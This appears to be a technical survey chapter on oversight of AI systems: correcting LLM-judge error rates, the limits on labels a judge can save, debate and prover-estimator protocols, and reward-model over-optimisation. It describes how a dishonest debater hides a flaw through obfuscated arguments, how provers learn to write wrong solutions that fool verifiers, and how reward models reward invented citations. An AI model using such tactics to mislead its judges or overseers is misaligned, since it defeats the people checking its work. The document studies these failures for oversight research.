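A judge can even rank models in reverse order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* for yes-or-no questions that the judge marks by comparing each answer with its own. Suppose every model under test gets right all the questions that the judge gets right, and some others as well. The judge's own answers to those others are wrong, so it marks correct answers to them as mistakes, and more accurate models get lower scores.

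An LLM judge can agree closely with people and still lead to false conclusions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated significance tests on raw judge scores and found that they too often showed differences that did not exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly, likely because a small, steady bias looks statistically significant when the judge's scores contain little random noise.

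### Correcting for the judge's error rates

If experts can find out how often the judge errs, simple algebra removes the bias. Let s be the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags, a the share of sound outputs that it flags by mistake, and g the share of all outputs that it flags. Then

g = s × f + a × (1 − f),

and solving for the true failure rate gives

f = (g − a) / (s − a).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. With g = 11.8%, s = 70% and a = 10%, it gives 0.018 / 0.60 = 3%, the correct value.

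To measure s and a, experts have to label outputs that the judge has also graded. When faults are rare, a small error in a can badly distort the corrected rate. If the experts' labels put a at 11% instead of 10%, the corrected rate falls to 1.4%, and at 12% it is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) allowed for this when using the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its classifier had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of comments, so the analysis reported zero whenever the classifier matched fewer than 3.2% of pairs. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge in a deployed transaction system found only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. It flagged nothing in one batch, so the correction could not recover a failure rate there.

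Dividing by s − a also magnifies sampling error. If experts have labelled n₁ faulty and n₀ sound outputs, and the judge has graded a very large number, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/n₀] / (s − a)².

In a random sample of 200 outputs with a 3% failure rate, about 6 are faulty and 194 are sound. An estimate that uses the judge then has a standard error, or typical distance from the truth, of 3.6 percentage points, which is more than the failure rate itself. If the experts simply counted the faults in the 200 outputs, the standard error would be 1.2 points.

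### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same labels differently. It takes the judge's average over many outputs and adds the average difference between expert and judge on the few that both have graded:

estimate = (judge's average on N outputs) + (average of expert minus judge on n gold-labelled outputs).

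Suppose the judge flags 11.8% of a day's outputs, and experts also read a random sample of 200. In that sample, the judge flags 24 outputs (12%) and the experts find 7 faulty (3.5%). The estimated fault rate is 11.8% + (3.5% − 12.0%) = 3.3%. The judge's bias affects both the 11.8% and the 12.0%, which enter the sum with opposite signs, so on average it cancels.

To see how precise the estimate is, write Y for the expert's verdict and J for the judge's, each 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise. The two averages come from separate samples, so their variances add:

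variance = Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n.

The judge costs little to run, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The method then improves on counting only if Var(Y − J) is smaller than Var(Y). In the example, Var(Y − J) is larger (0.098 against 0.029) because the judge raises so many false alarms.

A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge a weight w:

estimate = (experts' average on n outputs) + w × (judge's average on N outputs − judge's average on the same n).

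Setting w to 0 gives plain counting, and setting it to 1 gives the untuned method. For large N the variance is

[Var(Y) − 2w × Cov(Y, J) + w² × Var(J)] / n,

where Cov(Y, J), the covariance, measures how far the two verdicts rise and fall together. The variance is lowest when w = Cov(Y, J)/Var(J). Putting that value in leaves

Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between expert and judge. Plain counting has a variance of Var(Y)/n, so the judge multiplies the value of every gold label by

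1 / (1 − ρ²).

For the judge in the example, ρ² is 0.10 and the best weight is 0.17. The day's estimate becomes 3.5% + 0.17 × (11.8% − 12.0%), or 3.47%, and the 200 expert labels give as much precision as about 222 would without the judge. Although the judge agrees with the experts on 89% of outputs, it saves them only a tenth of their labelling.

The next table gives the standard error of each method for the same judge, with 200 gold labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

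| Method | True failure rate 3% | True failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Counting faults in the gold labels | 1.2 points | 3.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.6 points | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, untuned | 2.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 1.1 points | 2.8 points |

The judge is more useful at a 50% failure rate, where ρ² is 0.375 and each expert label is worth 1.6 labels without the judge. But high-stakes services ought to have low failure rates, where even a few false alarms outnumber the real faults.

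The three judge-based methods rank in the same order more generally. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples the untuned method has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect, and that tuning achieves the lowest possible variance for yes-or-no verdicts. They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 human comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, using human labels for 10% of them. The 90% confidence intervals for Claude's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with tuning. With the Rogan–Gladen correction they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with tuning, these judges appear to have saved no labels, because the standard formula gives intervals only 0.24 to 0.26 wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone.

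Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. According to the formula, a judge reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.67 when ρ² is 0.4 and 1.25 when it is 0.2. The saving may be smaller with few labels, because the analyst has to estimate the best weight from the same labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

Developers most want help from a judge when they have built a model better than any existing one. Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge's help is limited in this situation. They first showed that no unbiased method (one that is right on average) can beat tuned prediction-powered inference when verdicts are yes-or-no and the gold labels come from a uniform random sample. A judge can therefore reduce the number of gold labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²).

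Their main theorem compares how often the judge agrees with the gold label with how often the tested model is correct. If the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's accuracy, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The judge then at most doubles the value of each gold label, however many outputs it grades.

The limit comes from the uncertainty that even an almost ideal judge leaves for experts to resolve. Suppose a model is wrong on 4% of outputs, and the judge flags all of these plus an equal number of sound ones. The judge then agrees with the experts on 96% of outputs, which is also the model's accuracy. Its verdicts establish that 8% of outputs are suspect, but experts must find out what share of these are really wrong. If they label a random sample of 1,000 outputs, only about 80 will be suspect, and each of those is equally likely to be right or wrong. The estimated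 error rate has a standard error of 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.62 without the judge. Matching that precision without the judge would take 1.92 times as many labels.

If the experts labelled only the outputs the judge flagged, they would need one twenty-fourth as many labels as with random sampling. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes uniform sampling. But the experts would first need to know that the judge never misses an error, which they could learn only by reading outputs it had passed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people rate some outputs of every type, but more of the types where the judge predicts their ratings poorly.

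The ceiling on savings is higher when the judge is better at judging than the model is at its task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of expert labels needed by up to a factor of four, and with a tenth as many mistakes, by up to a factor of 20. Savings could therefore be larger for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. If instead the judge grades answers by comparing them with its own, and the model gets right everything the judge does and more, the saving is at most a factor of 1.125.

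A judge's high agreement with experts does not guarantee that it saves any expert labels. When 3% of outputs are faulty, a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts on 97% of outputs but saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real benchmarks, using models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. When the 57 MMLU subjects were analysed separately, the factor exceeded two on 6 of them with Claude judging the weaker GPT-4. Letting a judge state probabilities instead of choosing one answer helped somewhat, but did not lift the factor above two for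 any model stronger than the judge. Today's judges are much better, but so are the models they grade, and the theorem depends only on how the two compare.

### When a corrected judge does worse than no judge

In a large sample, tuned prediction-powered inference should never do worse than human labels alone, because it can set the judge's weight to zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction has no such safeguard. Lee and colleagues worked out when it does better than using the same labels to count failures directly. For a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers, their formula implies that the correction never does better if that accuracy is below 85.4%. At 90% accuracy, it does better for failure rates between 17% and 83%. At the 3% failure rate of the worked example, the judge would need to be at least 97.3% accurate.

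Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, a different benchmark.

Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison for 56 pairings of a judge with a model on MMLU-Pro. Only 6 pairings needed fewer human labels with the Rogan–Gladen correction than without a judge. In the best pairing, where GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, each human label was worth 1.45 labels used without a judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, it was right about 84% of the time, but the correction needed four times as many labels as direct counting. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing saved labels. These figures overstate the benefit because they leave out the effort of finding enough wrong answers to measure how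 often the judge misclassifies them. In the six favourable pairings, the judge saved money once the price of a human label passed a threshold, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55 depending on the pairing. Twenty minutes of a specialist's time will usually cost more than that, so for expert review the judge's accuracy matters more than its price.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is weak because it uses the gold labels only to measure the judge and ignores how many faults the experts found. Ignoring that count wastes information when the labels are a fair sample of current outputs, but helps when the labels are old. Suppose the failure rate rises from 3% to 10% after the experts have finished labelling, while the judge behaves as before. The judge now flags 16% of outputs. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true 10%, while untuned prediction-powered inference gives 7.2% and the tuned version only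 3.7%. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason.

Their argument requires s and a to stay the same, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that they can differ greatly between models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the gap s − a for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. In the case study, reusing one calibration for two models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Before developers can safely reuse old labels, they need new labels to check that the judge treats the new model's outputs as it treated the old outputs.

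Real human ratings can also be too noisy for a judge to predict. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested judges against workers' ratings and found that judge-assisted estimates typically varied as much as estimates from human ratings alone and had wider confidence intervals at every labelling budget. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the 1/(1 − ρ²) formula, each label combined with a judge would be worth no more than 1.09 labels without one.

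Some researchers accept a little bias to reduce variance, so the factor-of-two theorem does not apply to their methods. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the gold labels to set plausible ranges for s and a, then chooses the failure rate that best fits all the data within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that do not group the outputs. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best rival. If error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 1.1 and 1.4 times as many labels. The largest gains came when labels were scarcest.

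### An error rate does not identify the errors

All these corrections estimate an average, and none changes the judge's verdict on a particular output. In the worked example, the judge flags 1,180 outputs in a day, of which 210 contain a serious error, and passes 8,820, of which 90 do. The correction gives the manager a better estimate of the error rate, but it does not identify which of the passed outputs contain the 90 errors. The factor-of-two theorem also concerns measurement. It limits how far a judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed to evaluate a model, not how many errors the judge can help an expert find.

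If a hospital learns that 3% of its drafted replies contain a serious error, it can stop using the service or hire more reviewers. But it still has to find the day's 300 bad replies to keep them from reaching patients.

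## Complexity theory: protocols that need only a small human check

A developer can check a particular output with little human labour by having AI systems do most of the checking and leaving a person one small piece to judge. This requires a protocol, a set of rules for how the AI systems and the person interact, under which a correct judgement of that piece determines whether the whole output is correct. Researchers study such protocols with complexity theory, the branch of computer science concerned with how the time, memory or communication needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size.

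### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification in 2018. It starts with a person who can't answer a question but can split it into easier ones. As *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it, the person writes the subquestions, the current model answers them, the person combines the answers, and training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly. In the next round the improved model answers the subquestions, so the person can answer harder questions with the same effort.

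Human time goes into writing subquestions and combining answers. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the full tree contains 88,573 questions, too many for a person to work through. People therefore demonstrate these steps on some questions, and other models learn to imitate them. But even if the models answered 99.99% of the questions correctly, about nine answers would be wrong, and a person combining three answers can't easily tell when one depends on a mistake several levels down.

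Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in the same year, keeps the person as the judge, grading a model's work with help from AI assistants that people have already trained in the same way on easier tasks. A doctor grading a long treatment plan might have one assistant that lists drug interactions and another that compares the plan with guidelines. Each assistant has its own reward model, trained on doctors' grades for that narrower task. People therefore spend time grading at every level. OpenAI later tried a related approach on summaries of whole books.

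### Debate

In both schemes the person relies on helpers that may be wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's alternative was to give a second model a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Their debate game has five steps:

1. Two models, conventionally called Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
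4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice then switched to Hawaii, she would lose for abandoning her answer. The debate stays short because the debaters follow one line of argument until the loser has no reply that would change the judge's mind, instead of listing everything there is to say about Alaska and Bali.

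The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, a debater does best by telling the truth, and training should push both models towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test by experiment. They expect people to judge only some of the debates and a reward model to predict the verdicts on the rest. A deployed model would state its answer without a debate.

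*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical software case in which one model submits a large change to a codebase and another attacks it. The attacker claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step, and the attacker disputes one call to a library. The defender cites the library's documentation, and the attacker replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

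### Why a weak judge can settle a hard question

Debate resembles an interactive proof, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier, who asks questions and catches inconsistent replies. Under a 1992 theorem, a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE this way. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

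Irving and colleagues place debate on a ladder of such classes. A judge who answers questions unaided can handle only those with a fast method of solution. If a model proposes an answer x and the judge checks it, the judge can also handle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With one reply from Bob, Alice's answer stands if

there is an x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts (x, y).

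Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and widens the range of problems the judge can decide. If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, a fast judge watching perfect play can decide every problem in PSPACE. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves. There are far too many possible games to examine, but if two perfect players play one game, a novice can identify the winner by counting the score.

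Debate uses two provers, although one would be simpler, because the theorems about interactive proofs apply only to problems with a precise mathematical definition, and human judgement has none. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems are false for computations that may consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. Competition between two provers avoids this problem because the judge needs to settle only the point on which they differ.

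The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used images of handwritten digits, with a neural network as judge. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels chosen at random. When two debaters chose the pixels instead, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had named in advance, the judge picked the true digit on 88.9% of images. Its accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance. The debaters couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, as they could about a passage in a report.

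### A long report with one false line

Suppose a model writes a 4,096-line calculation of a safe drug dose, in which each line uses only the result of the line before. Line 2,741 mistakenly multiplies a dose per kilogram by a weight in pounds. Alice defends the calculation and Bob attacks it.

Alice first states the result after line 2,048. Bob accepts it, so the error must come later. She then states the result after line 3,072, which Bob rejects, so the error lies between lines 2,049 and 3,072. Each exchange halves the range, and after 12 exchanges only line 2,741 remains. The judge reads it and sees that it uses pounds. If Bob had challenged a correct report, the search would have ended at a correct line and Alice would have won.

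If Alice has written out the whole report, Bob can skip the halving and name the line. The judge then reads line 2,741 and the result it starts from. The table assumes 30 seconds to read and check a line.

| Method | Lines read | Time | Time for a report twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 4,096 | 34 hours | 68 hours |
| Halve the disputed range | 13 | 6.5 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Bob names the line | 2 | 1 minute | 1 minute |

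Halving is useful when the full argument is too long to write out, because Alice states only the results Bob asks about.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the saving in bits, the ones and zeros a judge has to read. They treat a computation as a network of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's address, its claimed value and its two inputs, which takes at most

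log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

For a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, 20 of which are the address. This is close to the minimum, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. The paper also proves that for any problem a debate can efficiently settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n.

These counts measure only the reading part of a person's work. A person can check a gate without thinking but may need an hour to understand one line of a contract. The figure of one minute per dispute is also for a single debate, and the service in the worked example sends out 10,000 outputs a day. Judging a debate on every output would take 167 hours a day, and the five experts have 40 between them. If they judged only the outputs that Bob disputed, they could settle 2,400 disputes a day. The 300 faulty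 outputs would take five hours, leaving time for 2,100 unfounded objections. The remaining risk would be the faults that Bob missed.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described such a failure in 2020, after it arose in debate experiments, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't tell which one is false, even if both debaters know that one must be.

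Suppose N is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice asserts that N is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into a million ranges and asserts that no range contains a factor. Exactly one of her million subclaims is false. To find it, Bob would have to factor N, which is thought to be infeasible for numbers of this size. If the rules require him to name a false subclaim, he can only guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

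The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would factor N. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a judge who sees Bob fail to find a flaw can't tell whether the argument is sound or obfuscated. If the judge ruled against Alice whenever Bob insisted there was a hidden flaw, Alice would also lose when her argument was long but sound.

### Doubly-efficient debate

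Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) address this by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that a person could check. In the factoring example, she would have to show the division for every candidate factor, which is infeasible, so she couldn't make the argument.

The researchers model a task as a set of instructions that takes T steps and sometimes consults human judgement. Alice writes the full record of the steps, Bob names one that he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. If human answers are consistent, the theorem gives these bounds:

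- An honest debater's work is proportional to T × log T, little more than the work of doing the task.
- The number of questions to a person is fixed, however large T is.

The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because the debaters do a moderate amount of work and the judge does much less. For a contract, the judge would read a fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. In exchange, Alice must produce an argument detailed enough for someone to verify by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2025 that, in the software example, she would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

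People often disagree, so the 2023 paper also treats each human answer as probabilistic. In one example, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study as clearly flawed. She must also predict the share of raters who would agree, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the question goes to a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her prediction.

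The number of raters depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to their answers. If changing every answer's probability by at most one percentage point can change the conclusion's probability by at most K points, the protocol needs a number of human answers proportional to K². That number doesn't grow with T, but it can be huge. With the constants in the published protocol, a dispute requires about 20 million answers when K is 1, because the raters' share must match Alice's prediction to within a sixth of a percentage point. When K is 10, it requires about 2 billion. The machine-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and a practical design could reduce the number by accepting a weaker guarantee, but it could still be too large to be practical.

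The guarantee is also modest. The judge accepts a right answer with probability at least 60% and a wrong one with probability at most 40%. To reduce both error rates to about 5%, a developer would have to run the protocol about 65 times and take the majority verdict.

### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol removes the need to write everything out, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins.

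In the factoring example, Bob can say that each range has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of containing no factor. Alice has no better idea than Bob where the factor is, so she can't reliably find a range where his figure is wrong. These small doubts are enough to defeat her argument, because one factor in any range makes N composite.

But the same doubts would defeat Alice if N really were prime and she used the same list of ranges. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success to an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the truth of the conclusion. An argument about a piece of code can be stable if it relies on many overlapping tests, since doubt about any one test matters little. Alice needs only one stable argument for her claim, and much shorter proofs exist for prime numbers. If she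 has no stable argument, the judge will reject her claim even if it is true.

The theorem protects against false claims whether or not the argument is stable. An honest estimator wins on average with about as much computation as the dishonest prover uses. The researchers argue that requiring stability is reasonable for human judgements, which are too imprecise to support an argument that depends on exact probabilities. Without stability, the protocol can reject a sound output. For a hospital or a court, that is safer than accepting a false one, though someone must then spend time handling the rejected output another way.

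The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given the others), which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version uses each subclaim's own probability instead.

### Prover-verifier games

Some researchers use prover-verifier games to train models to write answers that are easier to check. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges which are correct. The prover learns to write both correct solutions that convince the verifier and wrong ones that fool it, while the verifier learns from its mistakes. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that this training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. The training takes almost no human time if the problems have known answers. It is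 meant to reduce the time a reader needs per output, but it does not guarantee that an output the reader accepts is correct.

### When the reader makes mistakes

The debate theorems treat the human answer as the definition of the right one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow the human to be wrong. A person questions a single model about a fixed claim, checks one detail in each round, rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it after enough passes. The theory needs two bounds for each round:

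- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- 1 − c is the highest chance that the person carries out a check incorrectly, so c is the lowest chance of doing it correctly.

In the worst case, a badly executed check always passes a false claim. The chance that a false claim survives a round is then at most

1 − c × (1 − q),

and after n rounds it is at most that number raised to the power n. A true claim survives all n rounds with a probability of at least cⁿ, provided the model always supplies the details the person asks for. If the model might fail to, c is multiplied by the chance that it does supply them. Repetition therefore catches more false claims but also rejects more true ones.

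The table shows the worst case for a careful reader and a less careful one when each check takes two minutes and catches a false claim half the time (q = 0.5).

| Checks | Most reading per output | False claims accepted, c = 98% | True claims rejected, c = 98% | False claims accepted, c = 90% | True claims rejected, c = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 minutes | 51% | 2% | 55% | 10% |
| 3 | 6 minutes | 13% | 6% | 17% | 27% |
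| 5 | 10 minutes | 3.5% | 10% | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 0.1% | 18% | 0.3% | 65% |

Suppose a service wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. The careful reader can meet both targets only with exactly five checks, since four let through too many false claims and six reject too many true ones. The less careful reader can't meet them with any number of checks. Zhang and colleagues' own example tests whether a model has multiplied two tables of numbers correctly. With the reliability they assume, five is again the only number of checks that meets both targets.

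Most of the extra work from repetition goes to sound outputs. A false claim in the table usually fails early, so it takes about two checks on average, while a true one takes nearly all five. For the 10,000 outputs of the worked example, five checks by careful readers would take about 1,570 hours a day. That is less than half the 3,333 hours needed to read everything but far more than the 40 available. The readers would reject 290 of the 300 faulty outputs along with about 930 of the 9,700 sound ones, so three out of four rejections would be mistakes.

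A check that catches half of all false claims is also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference timetable that must meet 100 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of finding it. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, because with c at 90%, a person would need 332 passed random checks to get the chance of accepting a bad timetable below 5%. Over that many checks, they would also almost certainly reject a good timetable by mistake.

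Debate improves on this by replacing random choice with an opponent who looks for the fault. If Bob locates 90% of faults and the reader judges 98% of disputes correctly, a single check catches 88% of false claims. But repeating the debate adds little if Bob misses the same fault every time. Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not require rounds to be independent, but each bound must hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds. A reader's average success rate is not enough to justify c, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes the next check harder.

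Small checks must also be easier to carry out than one large check, or splitting the work gains nothing. Automated judges provide some evidence for this. Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026), in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, had Claude Opus 4.8 grade an attempt to replicate a research paper on 116 criteria. Its agreement with experts (kappa) was 0.60 when it graded all the criteria at once and 0.79 when the criteria were split among separate calls to the model. Giving the single call as much computation as the separate calls combined did not help. But smaller groups were not always better. In one comparison, kappa was 0.86 with groups of 32 criteria and 0.73 with single criteria.

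### What the theorems ask of a real reader

Zhang and colleagues did not test their protocol on people, so nobody has measured q or c for a doctor or lawyer questioning a model in this way. They ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the prescribed checks. On GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers that were right from the start and 15% of those that were wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test across many subjects, it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to check them.

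Human judges could fail in a similar way. Irving and colleagues worry that people will side with what they already believe, and suggest using several judges or training people to judge better. In the 2023 model of doubly-efficient debate, a mistake that all raters share counts as the truth, so the theorem gives an honest debater no way to overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list errors in human answers to some questions as an open problem.

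A small check may also be hard to understand in isolation. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, two debaters disagree about a proof of several thousand pages in a field the judge has never studied. They narrow the dispute to whether one statement follows from three others. The judge might be able to confirm the logic without knowing what the words mean, but a debater could hide a flaw in a step that looks logical. Other conclusions, such as diagnoses, often depend on weighing many pieces of evidence together. A debater can summarise the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary, but Irving and colleagues are unsure whether this gives the right result when the combined weight of the evidence isn't just the sum of its pieces.

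A 2020 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Each human judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, this exposed some invalid arguments, but judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The verdict of a debate that ends in a single disputed line would depend entirely on one such judgement.

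## Training experiments with few or weak human judgements

The debaters in these protocols are models trained using a limited number of human judgements. A reward model trained on those judgements scores millions of answers, so a language model learns mostly from the reward model's predictions of what people would prefer. Researchers have measured what happens when those predictions are based on too few labels, or on labels from people who can't judge the work well.

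### Pressing on a reward model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The larger n is, the more likely it is that a mistake in the scoring determines which answer the user receives.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this pressure affects true quality. Human judgements of so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. In what is called over-optimisation, as they selected answers more strongly by a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first, levelled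 off and then fell.

The researchers tracked the pressure with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true score closely follows

true score = d × (α − β × d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gives a similar curve, with β × ln d in place of β × d.

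The table applies the formula with invented values, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Quality is measured in standard deviations above the average quality of the language model's answers.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | True quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The quality of the reward model's top-scoring answer peaks when it is picked from about 150 answers. The one picked from 60,000 is hardly better than the one picked from four, although its reward model score is far higher.

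Luck explains part of the gap between score and quality. If a score is true quality plus random error, the top answer probably has an error in its favour. When the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of an answer's lead in score reflects better quality, on average. But with normally distributed errors, quality would still rise with the score, though more slowly. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues observed needs another explanation, such as errors that grow as answers become less like the ones people labelled. A reward model that has learned that good medical replies cite guidelines might give its highest score to a reply full of invented citations.

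### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons improved quality and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels did not.

They found no neat formula for the effect of extra labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since proposed one. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the truth and trained smaller ones on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best achievable gain in quality grew roughly in proportion to

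√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

If a developer lets K grow much beyond ln M, the model gains nothing and may get worse. Extra labels also have sharply diminishing returns. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 25%, and doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion. A laboratory with many labels of one kind will therefore get little from buying more of them. But the theory assumes that the developer picks the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality, and measures progress from one fixed starting model. Fresh comparisons between an improved model's answers fall outside these assumptions, which is probably one reason laboratories keep buying them.

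Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train the language model directly on preferences. Correcting for the model's tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem.

All three studies treated an AI model's verdicts as correct, so the researchers could afford to plot full curves. The results show how well one network can learn another's preferences from limited data. Aouad and colleagues found the same pattern when they added random noise to the labels, but human mistakes are often systematic, and hiring more labellers does not prevent a model from learning a mistake that most of them share.

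### Summaries of whole books

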